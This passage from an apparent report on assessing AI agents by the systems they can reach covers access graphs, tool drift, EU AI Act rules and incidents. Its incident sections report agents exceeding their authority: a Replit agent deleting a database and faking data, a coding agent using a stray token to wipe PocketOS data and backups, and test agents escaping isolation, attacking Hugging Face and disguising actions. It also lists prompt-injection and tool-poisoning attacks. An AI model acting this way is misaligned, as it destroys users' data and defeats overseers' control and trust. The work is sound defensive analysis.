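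If the firm applied this rule to the assistant's tools and the colleague's, the HR records and payroll would drop out of reach, much as they do when the workflow runs under the user's own account, but the customer database might not. The assistant leaves a file that the build job runs hours later with its own key. Because the assistant doesn't call the job, a rule that narrows authority only along calls would miss this connection. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that some systems, including those with shared memory, need an analysis of the whole graph.

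Some agents exist to do things their users can't. An agent that resets forgotten passwords has to use a permission that ordinary employees lack, so limiting it to the permissions it shares with its user (strict intersection) would stop it from working. The firm would have to give employees a narrow version of the permission or make an exception for the agent.

Researchers from Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania compared their system with one that checks only the user's role and a list of approved tools. The test had 1,936 actions, 842 of them unsafe.

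| Measure | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or held | 565 of 842 | 798 of 842 |
| Safe actions stopped or held | 23 of 1,094 | 46 of 1,094 |
| Delegations that weakened the security profile | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per check | 38 milliseconds | 71 milliseconds |

The 798 include 121 actions that the system held for human approval and 58 where it told the agent to save its work before the budget ran out. Tripathi and colleagues wrote both the policy and the main tests, and they counted an action as unsafe if it violated the policy. A system that enforces the policy should do well on these tests.

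The 44 unsafe actions that got through are more informative. Tripathi and colleagues trace them to wrong or missing information, such as mislabelled documents, incomplete descriptions of tools and out-of-date records about services. The worst category was attempts to escape a sandbox, where 9 of 43 got through because the system had not classified the commands fully. They express the general point as an inequality:

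P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts are wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

The algebra can reduce only the last term. If the firm hasn't recorded that the workflow runs as the colleague, the system will intersect the wrong sets.

### Agents that can create accounts or other agents

A graph search always finishes on a fixed map. Computing reach becomes much harder if agents can change the map by creating accounts, starting other agents or granting permissions, because today's R(a) may leave out things the agent could reach tomorrow.

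*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies a general form of this problem. It represents a system's permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands check whether certain rights are present and, if so, add or remove rights or create or destroy subjects and objects. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it.

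Their proof shows that the table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape. The rights a subject holds over itself record the symbol on that square and, if the machine is currently there, the machine's state. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine enters its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so none can predict every leak. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors elsewhere in the paper, but they also showed that it is undecidable whether a specific subject can gain a specific right over a specific object.

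The proof rules out a method that works for all systems, but an answer may still be possible for a particular firm or for systems with suitable restrictions. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1988) reviews several restricted models, and *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (Li and Tripunitara, 2005) adds a common one in which owners decide who gets access to their files.

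| Restriction | Can an algorithm always answer? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each command makes only one change | Yes | Harrison and colleagues |
| Nothing new can be created | Yes, but probably in exponential time | Harrison and colleagues |
| Nothing can be deleted, and commands check up to two rights | No | Bishop |
| Nothing can be deleted, and commands check only one right | Yes | Bishop |
| Rights move only by fixed "take" and "grant" rules | Yes, in linear time | Bishop |
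| Children get no more rights than their parents, and types of subject can't create each other in a circle | Yes | Bishop |
| Owners control access under the Graham-Denning scheme | Yes, in cubic time | Li and Tripunitara |

The take-grant model and the Graham-Denning scheme both allow unlimited creation, so creation alone does not make the problem unsolvable. Whether it can be solved depends on what the creator can give the new subject and what the new subject can do next. Entra's cap of 250 agents per blueprint helps keep the number of cases finite, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem can take impractically long to solve even when nobody can create anything, if rights can be granted and removed.

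The rule about parents and children is the easiest to apply to agents. The firm could let the meeting assistant create helpers if a helper never gets a permission that the assistant lacks and helpers can't create new assistants. As long as nobody else gives the helpers more access, they add nothing to what the assistant could already affect.

If the firm can't enforce such a rule, it can use one node to represent all the agents the assistant might create, and give that node every permission any of them could receive. This keeps the map finite, so the search finishes. The result may be too high, but it won't be too low as long as the map includes every way of granting access and no step depends on a permission being absent.

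Harrison and colleagues also suggested deleting trusted people from the table before running the analysis. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe", since an owner can always give a right away. Li and Tripunitara object that a trusted person who never starts anything harmful can still be an intermediary. In the meeting assistant's case, the firm might remove the HR administrator's account from the map because the administrator is honest. The assistant's computed reach would then fall from nine to six, but the route to payroll would still be open.

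### Too many edges or too few

On an ordinary map, adding an edge can never reduce R(a), so false edges can only make the result too high and missing edges can only make it too low. A single error can have a large effect, because it can add or remove everything beyond that edge.

Adding the people left out of the example would give the assistant, and any other agent that can send mail, a path to almost every system in the firm. Those paths may be possible, but finding them doesn't help anyone decide which agent to worry about.

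One remedy is to run the search twice, once with only the edges the firm is sure of and once with the doubtful ones added. Suppose nobody knows whether the colleague's workflow accepts free-form requests or only posts a fixed list of action items. The assistant reaches six nodes without the edge from the workflow to the colleague's account, and nine with it. Reporting a range of six to nine is more honest than reporting either number alone, and the gap is a reason for the firm to check how the workflow works.

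Missing edges are harder to notice. If the map lacks the link from the workflow's sign-in to the colleague's account, the computed reach is six. The firm would get the same number after fixing the problem, so nobody can tell from the result alone whether the system was repaired or the map is incomplete. The example probably has such a gap, because it has no edges leaving the mailbox, and many services send password-reset links by email. An assistant that can read those emails may be able to take over the corresponding accounts, which would put its true reach above nine.

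The firm can find out which edges matter most by deleting each one in turn and repeating the search. In the example, deleting the edge from the assistant to the workflow puts four nodes out of reach, deleting the one from the workflow to the colleague's account puts three out of reach, and deleting the one from the shared files to the build job puts two out of reach. Those are the edges to verify by hand. The firm can test for unrecorded connections only by adding the ones it suspects, such as the password resets, and seeing what else the agent could then reach.

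## How to keep the result up to date

An agent's computed reach is correct only for the day someone collected the data. After that, people change jobs, connect systems and grant permissions, usually without thinking about the agent. The nine nodes the meeting assistant can reach could have built up over a year.

| Month | Kind of change | What happened | Nodes in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Installation | The firm gives the assistant the calendar, mailbox and shared files | 3 |
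| March | New tool | The IT team adds the colleague's workflow, which only posts a fixed list of action items | 4 |
| May | Changed tool | The colleague rewrites the workflow to accept free-form requests, which opens the colleague's account to its users | 5 |
| June | Promotion | The colleague becomes an HR administrator, with control of HR records and payroll | 7 |
| September | New dependency | A developer saves a script in the shared files, and the nightly build job runs it | 8 |
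| October | New credential downstream | A database administrator gives the build job a key to the customer database | 9 |

After March, the assistant's reach grew from four nodes to nine, although its model, instructions and tool list stayed the same. The database administrator may never have heard of the assistant.

Access tends to accumulate, partly because few systems remove it automatically. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them dynamically or letting them expire. Reach can still shrink, for instance when someone leaves the firm and loses their accounts.

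### Tools that change under the same name

A supplier can change a tool without anyone at the firm changing a setting. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs that offer tools this way are called MCP servers, and a public registry lists thousands of them.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in that registry. About 51% had changed what they advertised, and 41% had done so without changing any identifier. The 41% includes servers whose developers only reworded a description, so it overstates the danger. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Many may have just changed hosting company, but an agent that kept using the tool would be sending its requests to a different machine.

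The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so comparing its entries can't show whether a tool now does something new. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%.

Checking version numbers won't catch every change in a tool's behavior either. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated tests of tools on 16 servers, in which seven tools began to respond differently while every recorded server version stayed the same. Some of these differences are harmless. For example, one of the tools reports current conditions, so its output should change. A firm that reassessed an agent whenever a tool's output differed would waste a lot of time.

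### Scans, change events and logs

The simplest way to keep a map current is to collect all the data again at fixed intervals. SpecterOps tells customers that daily collection is usually enough for directory data, which changes slowly. It suggests collecting login sessions and the groups on individual computers more often, for example every seven hours, and recommends every three to six hours for the most privileged tier. A scan finds a change even if nobody announced it, provided the collector can read the system and the change is still there when the scan runs.

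The alternative is to update the map whenever a system reports a change. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, does this to detect resources that customers have shared outside their own organisation. Its software analyses a new or changed policy within about 30 minutes. Occasionally the notification doesn't arrive, and a periodic scan picks up the change within 24 hours. AWS runs a daily analysis of who inside an organisation can reach a chosen critical resource.

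Some systems may send incomplete change events, or none at all. The June promotion would probably produce an event, because an administrator has to add the colleague to a group. But the event wouldn't mention the assistant, so the software would need the map to link the event to it. A supplier who changes a tool on its own server may not send an event.

Activity logs record what agents have done, so they are a poor guide to what else agents could do. But they can expose errors in the map, such as when a log shows the workflow opening a payroll record and the map has no route from the workflow to payroll. Logs can also help reduce an agent's reach. AWS can generate a policy that contains only the actions an account used during a chosen period, and the firm can then remove the account's other permissions. The period has to be long enough to cover infrequent tasks, or the firm will remove permissions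 it still needs, such as one that payroll uses only in December.

| Method | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic scan | Hours to days | Anything that appears and disappears between scans, and systems the collector can't read |
| Change events | Minutes | Systems that send no events, and lost notifications |
| Activity logs | None, once the agent uses the access | Access that the agent has never used |

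Rechecking whatever has changed most in the past may miss most later changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this approach on 19,099 MCP registry entries. Rechecking the 5% with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the already known entries whose descriptions later changed. Few entries had any history to rank them by, and roughly half of all description changes were in new entries. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry as soon as its text changes, and rechecking all entries regularly. The study covers short registry descriptions rather than permissions, but new agents have no history either, so ranking agents by past changes would miss them too.

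### Why removing an edge takes more work than adding one

After each change, the firm has to update the set of nodes that an agent can reach. Repeating the whole graph search always works, but reusing the previous result often takes less computation.

Adding an edge takes little computation. When the build job gets its key in October, the program finds that the job is already marked as reachable and the customer database isn't. It marks the database and continues the search from there, without revisiting anything it marked earlier. *Fully Dynamic Single-Source Reachability in Practice* (Hanauer, Henzinger and Schulz, 2019) explains that each addition takes constant time on average over a long series, because the program never marks a node twice.

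Removing an edge can mean rechecking everything beyond it. For each node, the program stores the edge through which it first found that node. If the firm deletes an edge that isn't one of these, the result doesn't change. If it deletes the edge from the workflow to the colleague's account, then the account, the HR records and payroll may no longer be within reach, and the program has to search backward from each one for another path. If the build job also had a key to payroll, payroll would stay within reach, but the account and the HR records would not.

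In the worst case, these backward searches take longer than starting again. Hanauer and colleagues therefore have the program stop searching and recompute everything if the deletion leaves too many nodes to recheck. This worked very well in their experiments on random and real graphs.

*Partially Dynamic Single-Source Shortest Paths in Almost-Linear Time* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives methods that can now, in theory, handle additions alone or deletions alone in a total running time that grows only slightly faster than the number of edges. An access map has both kinds of change, which is harder. *Breaking Two Barriers for Dynamic Planar Reachability* (Karczmarz and Włodarczyk, 2026) reports that no known method beats an ordinary graph search on maps with relatively few edges if queries are as frequent as changes. There is also a proof that a substantially faster method would need lengthy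 preparation, but it depends on an unproven hypothesis about finding cycles in graphs. Karczmarz and Włodarczyk mention a recent announcement that a related hypothesis, about shortest paths, is false.

The difficulty hardly matters for a single firm. If one search takes five seconds, repeating it for 500 agents takes about 42 minutes, which is fine for a nightly job. When someone adds or removes an edge during the day, one backward search from the edge's starting point finds the agents that the change could affect, and only those need a new result.

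### How often a rating is out of date

Suppose that changes to an agent's reach arrive at random, λ times a day on average, and the firm scans every T days. The rating is correct immediately after a scan. The chance that it's still correct t days later is e^(−λt), the probability that no change has arrived by then. Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the rating is current, so the share for which it is out of date is

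1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived the formula for the current share to work out how often a search engine should revisit web pages. With one change every ten days (λ = 0.1), the results are:

| Time between scans | λT | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 5% |
| 7 days | 0.7 | 28% |
| 30 days | 3 | 68% |

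The rate of 0.1 is only an illustration. The meeting assistant changed five times after installation. At five changes a year, a weekly scan would leave its rating out of date less than 5% of the time.

The formula assumes that changes happen independently at a constant rate, that every scan is instant and complete, and that no change cancels an earlier one. Real changes come in bunches. A reorganisation might alter 20 permissions in one afternoon, with no more changes for months. The rating would then be out of date less often than if those 20 changes were spread out.

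Rates of change also differ between systems. In Bharti's data, three-quarters of the entries with enough observations never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. If every entry were equally likely to change, 35.8% would be expected to change within 30 days, but the measured figure was 11.9%.

Suppose nine out of ten agents never change and the tenth changes once a day on average. The average rate across the ten is still 0.1 changes per day, but with weekly scans their ratings are out of date only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 28% if all ten changed at that rate. However, anyone relying on the tenth agent's rating will find it out of date 86% of the time.

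The same reasoning shows how much change events help. If every change produced an event and the firm processed it within 30 minutes, a rating at λ = 0.1 would be out of date about 0.2% of the time. If one change in ten produced no event and had to wait for a weekly scan, the figure would rise to nearly 4%, slightly better than with a daily scan alone. Almost all of that 4% would come from the changes without events, so the firm would gain much more from finding the systems that send no events than from processing the other systems' events faster.

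### Agents nobody registered, and agents that don't last

Scanning doesn't help with an agent that is missing from the map. These shadow agents are hard to count. The 28% figure from the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata survey is indirect evidence at best, because it concerns tracing agents' actions to a responsible human. Strata, an identity company, also has an interest in the problem looking large.

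The firm can still estimate what unregistered agents could reach. An agent that uses an employee's login generally has that employee's permissions, and the employee's account is already on the map. The firm can compute what each employee's account could reach and treat that as a provisional figure for any unregistered agent using it. It can then use these figures to decide which employees it most needs to ask about their agents. It could also check logs for traces of agents, such as traffic to an AI company's servers or hundreds of requests made overnight with a personal key.

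Unused permissions are easier to measure, and a firm can check its own accounts instead of relying on an industry average. AWS offers a tool that lists unused roles, keys and passwords, and the actions that active accounts have permission for but don't use. AWS charges by the number of accounts it analyses, so it has a commercial interest in customers using the tool. A permission that nobody has used for a year still counts towards reach, but removing it usually causes the least disruption.

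Some agents and credentials exist only briefly. If an agent runs for two hours at a random time, a daily scan has a 1 in 12 chance of detecting it, and a weekly scan has a 1 in 84 chance. Tools can be short-lived too. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing MCP servers disappeared in the three days between measurements.

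If one node on the map stands for all the helpers the meeting assistant might create, the firm doesn't have to find each helper while it's running. It can check the log of created helpers to confirm that none received more access than the node allows for.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

An agent may also change so much that its original assessment no longer legally covers it. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act sets this threshold at "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is sold or first used, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

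Nannini and colleagues apply this to three kinds of change in an agent's behaviour:

- Choosing from a documented set of tools, or looking up documents, is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- Updating the model with data from its use is a candidate for substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't cover it.
- Emergent drift, such as combining tools in new ways or building up memories that alter later behaviour, is the hardest to classify, because the provider may not notice it.

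A promotion like the one in June fits none of these. Suppose the high-risk CV ranker worked under a recruiter's account, and the firm made that recruiter an HR administrator. The ranker's reach would grow, but its behaviour would stay the same. On a narrow reading, nobody has changed the AI system, but on a broader one, the account is part of the system as the firm uses it, and the promotion may well affect compliance with the cybersecurity requirements.

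The European Commission's general guide to product rules doesn't settle it. The guide treats a product as new when a software update changes its functions or performance in a way the initial risk assessment didn't anticipate, the update also changes the hazard or increases the risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. The recruiter's promotion increases the risk but involves no software update and no new supply. Nannini and colleagues think the test suits separate updates rather than systems that change continuously, and they call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

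They also make the stronger claim that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. A provider who can't tell when an agent has left the range of behaviour covered by its assessment can't show that human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging still meet the requirements. The provider also can't carry out post-market monitoring, the Article 72 duty to keep checking a high-risk system after its sale.

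The reasoning is persuasive, but "currently" is too strong because Nannini and colleagues were writing before the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The conclusion also applies only to untraceable drift. They propose saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing the agent when the difference passes a threshold. A provider who does this well could avoid the objection.

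Drift in an agent's reach should be easier to trace than drift in its behaviour, because most changes in reach are recorded in some system's settings. But the proposed snapshots could miss it, since a snapshot of the meeting assistant's tools, memory and policies might look the same in October as in May even if its reach had changed. The firm would also have to save the computed reach, and the provider would need the customer's cooperation to see it.

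### Which changes should trigger a new assessment

A reassessment takes people's time, so the firm needs a rule for when to do one. A simple way to test some possible rules is to apply them to the meeting assistant's year. The critical assets here are the HR records, payroll and the customer database.

| Rule for reassessing the assistant | Months in which it applies |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the assistant's own settings | March |
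| Its reach changes at all | March, May, June, September, October |
| Its reach has grown by half since the last assessment | May, September |
| A new critical asset becomes reachable | June, October |

Watching only the assistant's settings misses everything important. Reassessing after every change in reach would catch every change, but it isn't practical. If each agent's reach changes once every ten days, 500 agents would need about 18,000 assessments a year.

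Counting nodes is a surprisingly poor way to decide when to review a rating. The rule prompts reviews in May and September, when nothing critical had just come into reach, but not in June, when payroll did, or in October, when the customer database did. Reviewers would notice the route to payroll in September, three months late, and would probably not notice the customer database until much later. A different threshold would prompt reviews in different months, but they would be the right months only by luck.

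The rule about critical assets picks out the right two months, but it has weaknesses. If the assistant could already read the HR records and then gained permission to delete them, the rule would not apply, because no new asset would have become reachable. It also doesn't cover changes in who can influence the agent. If the firm opened the assistant to the public without a sign-in, many more people could use it, but its reach would stay the same. And in a badly configured network, where most accounts already have a path to everything, the rule would never apply again, so the firm would have to fix the network before the rule was useful.

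A better rule would therefore call for a new assessment when any of these things happens:

- A critical asset comes within reach.
- The agent gains a more damaging or less reversible action on a critical asset it could already reach.
- A new group of people, especially outsiders, can give the agent instructions or write something it reads.

Software can run these checks after every change and involve a person only when one of them applies. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, similarly distinguishes changes that call for a re-evaluation from the smaller number that alter what an agent may do. Shajari's system can also restrict an agent immediately, for example by requiring human approval, and restore its authority later, though it has been tested only in simulated trading. In June, the firm could have similarly suspended the workflow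 until someone had looked at it.

A suspension also has to cover work already under way. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order, which then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence. Each approval carries a version number, so the software at the final step can detect that this one is out of date and reject the order.

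These rules concern reach, but an assessment can expire for other reasons. Shajari describes a trading agent tested in calm markets. If the market collapses, the agent's model, tools and credentials stay the same, but the tests no longer justify letting it trade alone. The firm would need a separate trigger for reassessing an agent when conditions differ from those it was tested in.

Some changes call for a refusal instead of a reassessment. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) separates changes that cancel an earlier permission from those that must never raise the upper limit a user has set. If the firm decided that the meeting assistant must never have a route to payroll, software could test each proposed permission against that limit before it took effect. AWS already lets customers check whether an edited policy would grant access that the existing one does not. If such a check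 had used a map of what each agent can reach, the database administrator in October would have seen, before handing over the key, that the key would also open the customer database to the meeting assistant.

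## Whether reach predicts harm: incidents and experiments

Mapping every agent's reach and keeping the map current takes a lot of work, which is only worth doing if knowing an agent's reach helps predict harm in ways that knowing its purpose doesn't. In principle, reach limits how bad an incident can get, since an agent can't delete a database it has no route to. The likelihood of an incident depends on other things, such as the agent's propensity to misbehave and how many outsiders can influence it.

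Suppose p is the chance that an agent causes harm this year, and V is the largest loss it could cause through everything in its reach. Its expected loss is then at most

p × V

One agent might have a V of $10 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, so its expected loss is at most $10,000. Another might have a V of only $200,000 but a 1 in 5 chance of causing harm, so its expected loss is at most $40,000. Rating them by reach alone would put the first agent 50 times higher, although the second may well cause the larger loss. These maximums also depend on having a complete map, and they leave out harm that doesn't pass through any system on the map.

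### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. It held OAuth tokens, credentials that let it access customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database, without a password. In August 2025 an intruder stole those tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used them from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

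The thief then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues judged that the thief mainly wanted these credentials. Customer records are a plausible place to look, because people paste passwords into support requests.

The investigators initially underestimated what the stolen tokens could reach. Their first report, relying on information from Salesloft, said the theft did not affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later they found that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised. The thief could open only mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the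 same company.

The thief held the tokens and didn't need to persuade Drift to do anything, so a test of how well it resisted manipulation would not have predicted the theft.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using a coding agent from Replit to build software. According to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter code, deleted the live production database and fabricated data to cover up the error. The agent could write directly to that database, so the path to the harm had a single step.

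The OECD entry calls the loss permanent, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually after the agent told him this wouldn't work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating development databases from production databases. Before that, many other customers' agents presumably had the same reach as Lemkin's, so a map of what each agent could reach would not have singled his out.

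In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes management software for car rental companies, and all the backups stored with it. The agent, from Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to reports in the AI Incident Database, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched the code, found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to carry out the deletion, which took nine seconds.

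PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web domains, and had in effect rated it by that purpose. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes PocketOS's founder, Crane, as saying that nobody at the company knew the token also worked for every other operation in Railway's interface, including deleting volumes.

The most recent other backup was three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that, in a database incident of this kind, deleting the backup after the production data "required no additional capability", and recommends that no credential available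 to an agent should be able to delete or alter recovery data.

Nobody attacked PocketOS. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "accidental meltdown" for harmful behaviour that follows an ordinary error, such as a missing file, without any malicious input. Capable agents respond to such errors by looking for other ways to finish the task, and in doing so they can string several steps together much as an attacker would. Multiplying accident probabilities along a path would therefore understate the risk.

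### What a map would have shown

A map of permission settings would have given useful warning in two of these three cases.

| Incident | What the map would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Customer records in Salesforce and connected mailboxes | Passwords and cloud keys inside those records |
| Replit | The production database | Nothing important |
| PocketOS | The staging environment and the code | The token in the code, and so the production database and backups |

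The firms would have needed to scan their records and code for stored credentials to find the missing routes. PocketOS would also have had to check what its token could do, because an analyst who found the token and labelled it "web domains" would still have drawn the map wrongly.

A rating by purpose would have flagged none of the three, because neither sales chat nor software development is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. That's partly because the Act mainly aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a start-up's lost database mostly harms the start-up itself.

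These cases also favour reach as a predictor of harm because people notice when a database disappears, while job applicants rarely find out that a system ranked them unfairly. Nobody counted the agents that had equally broad access in 2025 and did no harm.

### Agents that found their own way out

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a harder case for rating agents by reach. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test and intended each agent to attack a practice target in isolation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of the agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the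 test was scored.

Formally, these agents had very little access. They could install software through a shared internal service, and those permissions also let them leave each other messages. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's models also used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet.

A careful map might have included the first of these routes. One agent could write to the shared service and another could read from it, and Parisel's test for connections between agents checks for this. The second route could not have been on any map, because the defenders didn't know about the flaw.

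So a capable agent may find edges that are missing from the map, which means its computed reach is only a minimum. One precaution is to assume that the barrier around an agent will fail, add an edge across it, and run the search again. If the agent's reach then grows from four nodes to the whole company, the firm is depending heavily on that one barrier.

METR found that the agents together reached milestones none of them could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Rating each agent separately would miss what they can do together.

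Agents with similar access also behaved differently in this incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and only about 1,200 used the message board. The ones that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because of a mistake.

METR's inquiry had limits. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Logs are therefore less dependable for correcting a map when the agents are this capable.

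Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

### Equal success rates, unequal damage

Security tests usually record whether an attack on an agent succeeded, but not how much harm followed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) argues that this discards the information defenders need most. The paper instead grades the severity of each action. This showed that a defence with a reported attack-success rate of zero still let an agent leak information through an unfiltered tool.

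DamageFlow, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures the damage directly. The paper that introduces it, *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, describes simulated email, document search, a code repository and a registry of tools. It also specifies extensions for calendars, customer records and file systems. The agents face four kinds of attack:

- prompt injection through material the agent reads
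- tool poisoning, where a tool itself carries the malicious instruction
- tool shadowing, where a malicious tool interferes with the use of a trusted one
- multi-agent relay, where one agent passes the malicious instruction to another

After each run, software compares the state of the systems with their state before the run. The score depends only on what changed, not on the agent's account of events. That is a sensible choice because an agent's account can be wrong, as it was when Replit's agent told Lemkin that his data couldn't be recovered.

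The resulting Blast Radius Score covers only unauthorised effects. It reflects how sensitive the affected resource is, how serious the action is, how far the effects spread, and how hard recovery is. If an attacker got the meeting assistant to add a false calendar entry, the score would be low, because someone could delete the entry in seconds. If the assistant emailed the personnel files to a stranger, the score would be high on sensitivity and recovery, since nobody can recall the files.

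In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same attack-success rate (20%), but their Blast Radius Scores differed by a factor of 89. A buyer who saw only the success rates would have thought the two agents equally safe.

This is strong evidence that success rates are a poor guide to damage, at least in a small simulation. It is weaker evidence that reach would have predicted the difference, because the score measures what the agents did, not what they could have done. Two agents with identical access could get very different scores if one deleted a repository and the other only drafted a misleading message.

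The paper also tests a defence called BlastGuard, which turns the user's request into a small graph of the permissions the task needs and tracks which text came from untrusted sources. Before any tool call that would change something, BlastGuard does a trial run, checks the firm's policy and issues a narrowly limited token. It also keeps a log for undoing the change. BlastGuard reduced the unauthorised damage in the pilot, and the agents kept 87.5% of their usefulness on harmless tasks. Narrower permissions are only one part of this defence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reducing reach.

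### Experiments that change what an agent can access

A cleaner test would keep the tasks the same and vary only the access. *Lingering Authority* (2026) comes close to this with coding agents. It compares several ordinary ways of limiting access with a system called PORTICO, which grants access to a particular resource for a particular kind of action, then withdraws it when the relevant phase of the task ends.

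| Access | Share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Full access | 100% |
| Fixed list of approved tools | 82% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% |
| PORTICO | 0% (0 of 85 runs) |

The average blast radius was 6.65 with full access and zero with PORTICO. In another test of 20 runs, agents under the ordinary limits finished every task but took one forbidden detour in each run. Under PORTICO, they finished all 20 with no forbidden detours.

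PORTICO's zero is unsurprising, since a system that removes forbidden options should score well on a count of forbidden actions. The middle rows are more informative because they show that giving the agents a shorter list of tools lowered their exposure, but the agents still overstepped in more than four runs out of five. A firm that slightly reduces an agent's permissions may therefore limit the worst outcome without making incidents much rarer.

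Other work suggests that nearby systems matter most when there's no attacker. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents software that checks an AI's proposed repairs to failing online services. It estimates the damage from an action a as

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

where the sum covers every service s within three steps of the one being repaired, w(s) is the amount of traffic that s handles on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the probability that the action makes s work worse. The software stops at three steps because a pilot study found that effects further away contributed less than 2% of the total degradation.

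That figure describes faults spreading between services, not agents using permissions, so it may not apply to agents. An intruder doesn't weaken with distance as a fault does, which is why following whole chains made such a difference in the Heat-ray study. Still, even the PocketOS path was short, running from the agent to the code, then to the token, then to the database.

An agent's place in a larger system also affects how much damage it can do. *PEAR* (2025) studies systems in which one agent plans the work and another carries it out. Attacks on the planner caused more severe failures because its errors spread into every subtask, while a compromised executor usually spoiled only its own part. In tests on a system of six agents, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that attacks designed to spread from agent to agent succeeded 28% of the time, less often than some simpler attacks,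 but did the most damage when they worked. Ranking the attacks by likelihood alone would therefore have placed these too low.

### The same access, different behaviour

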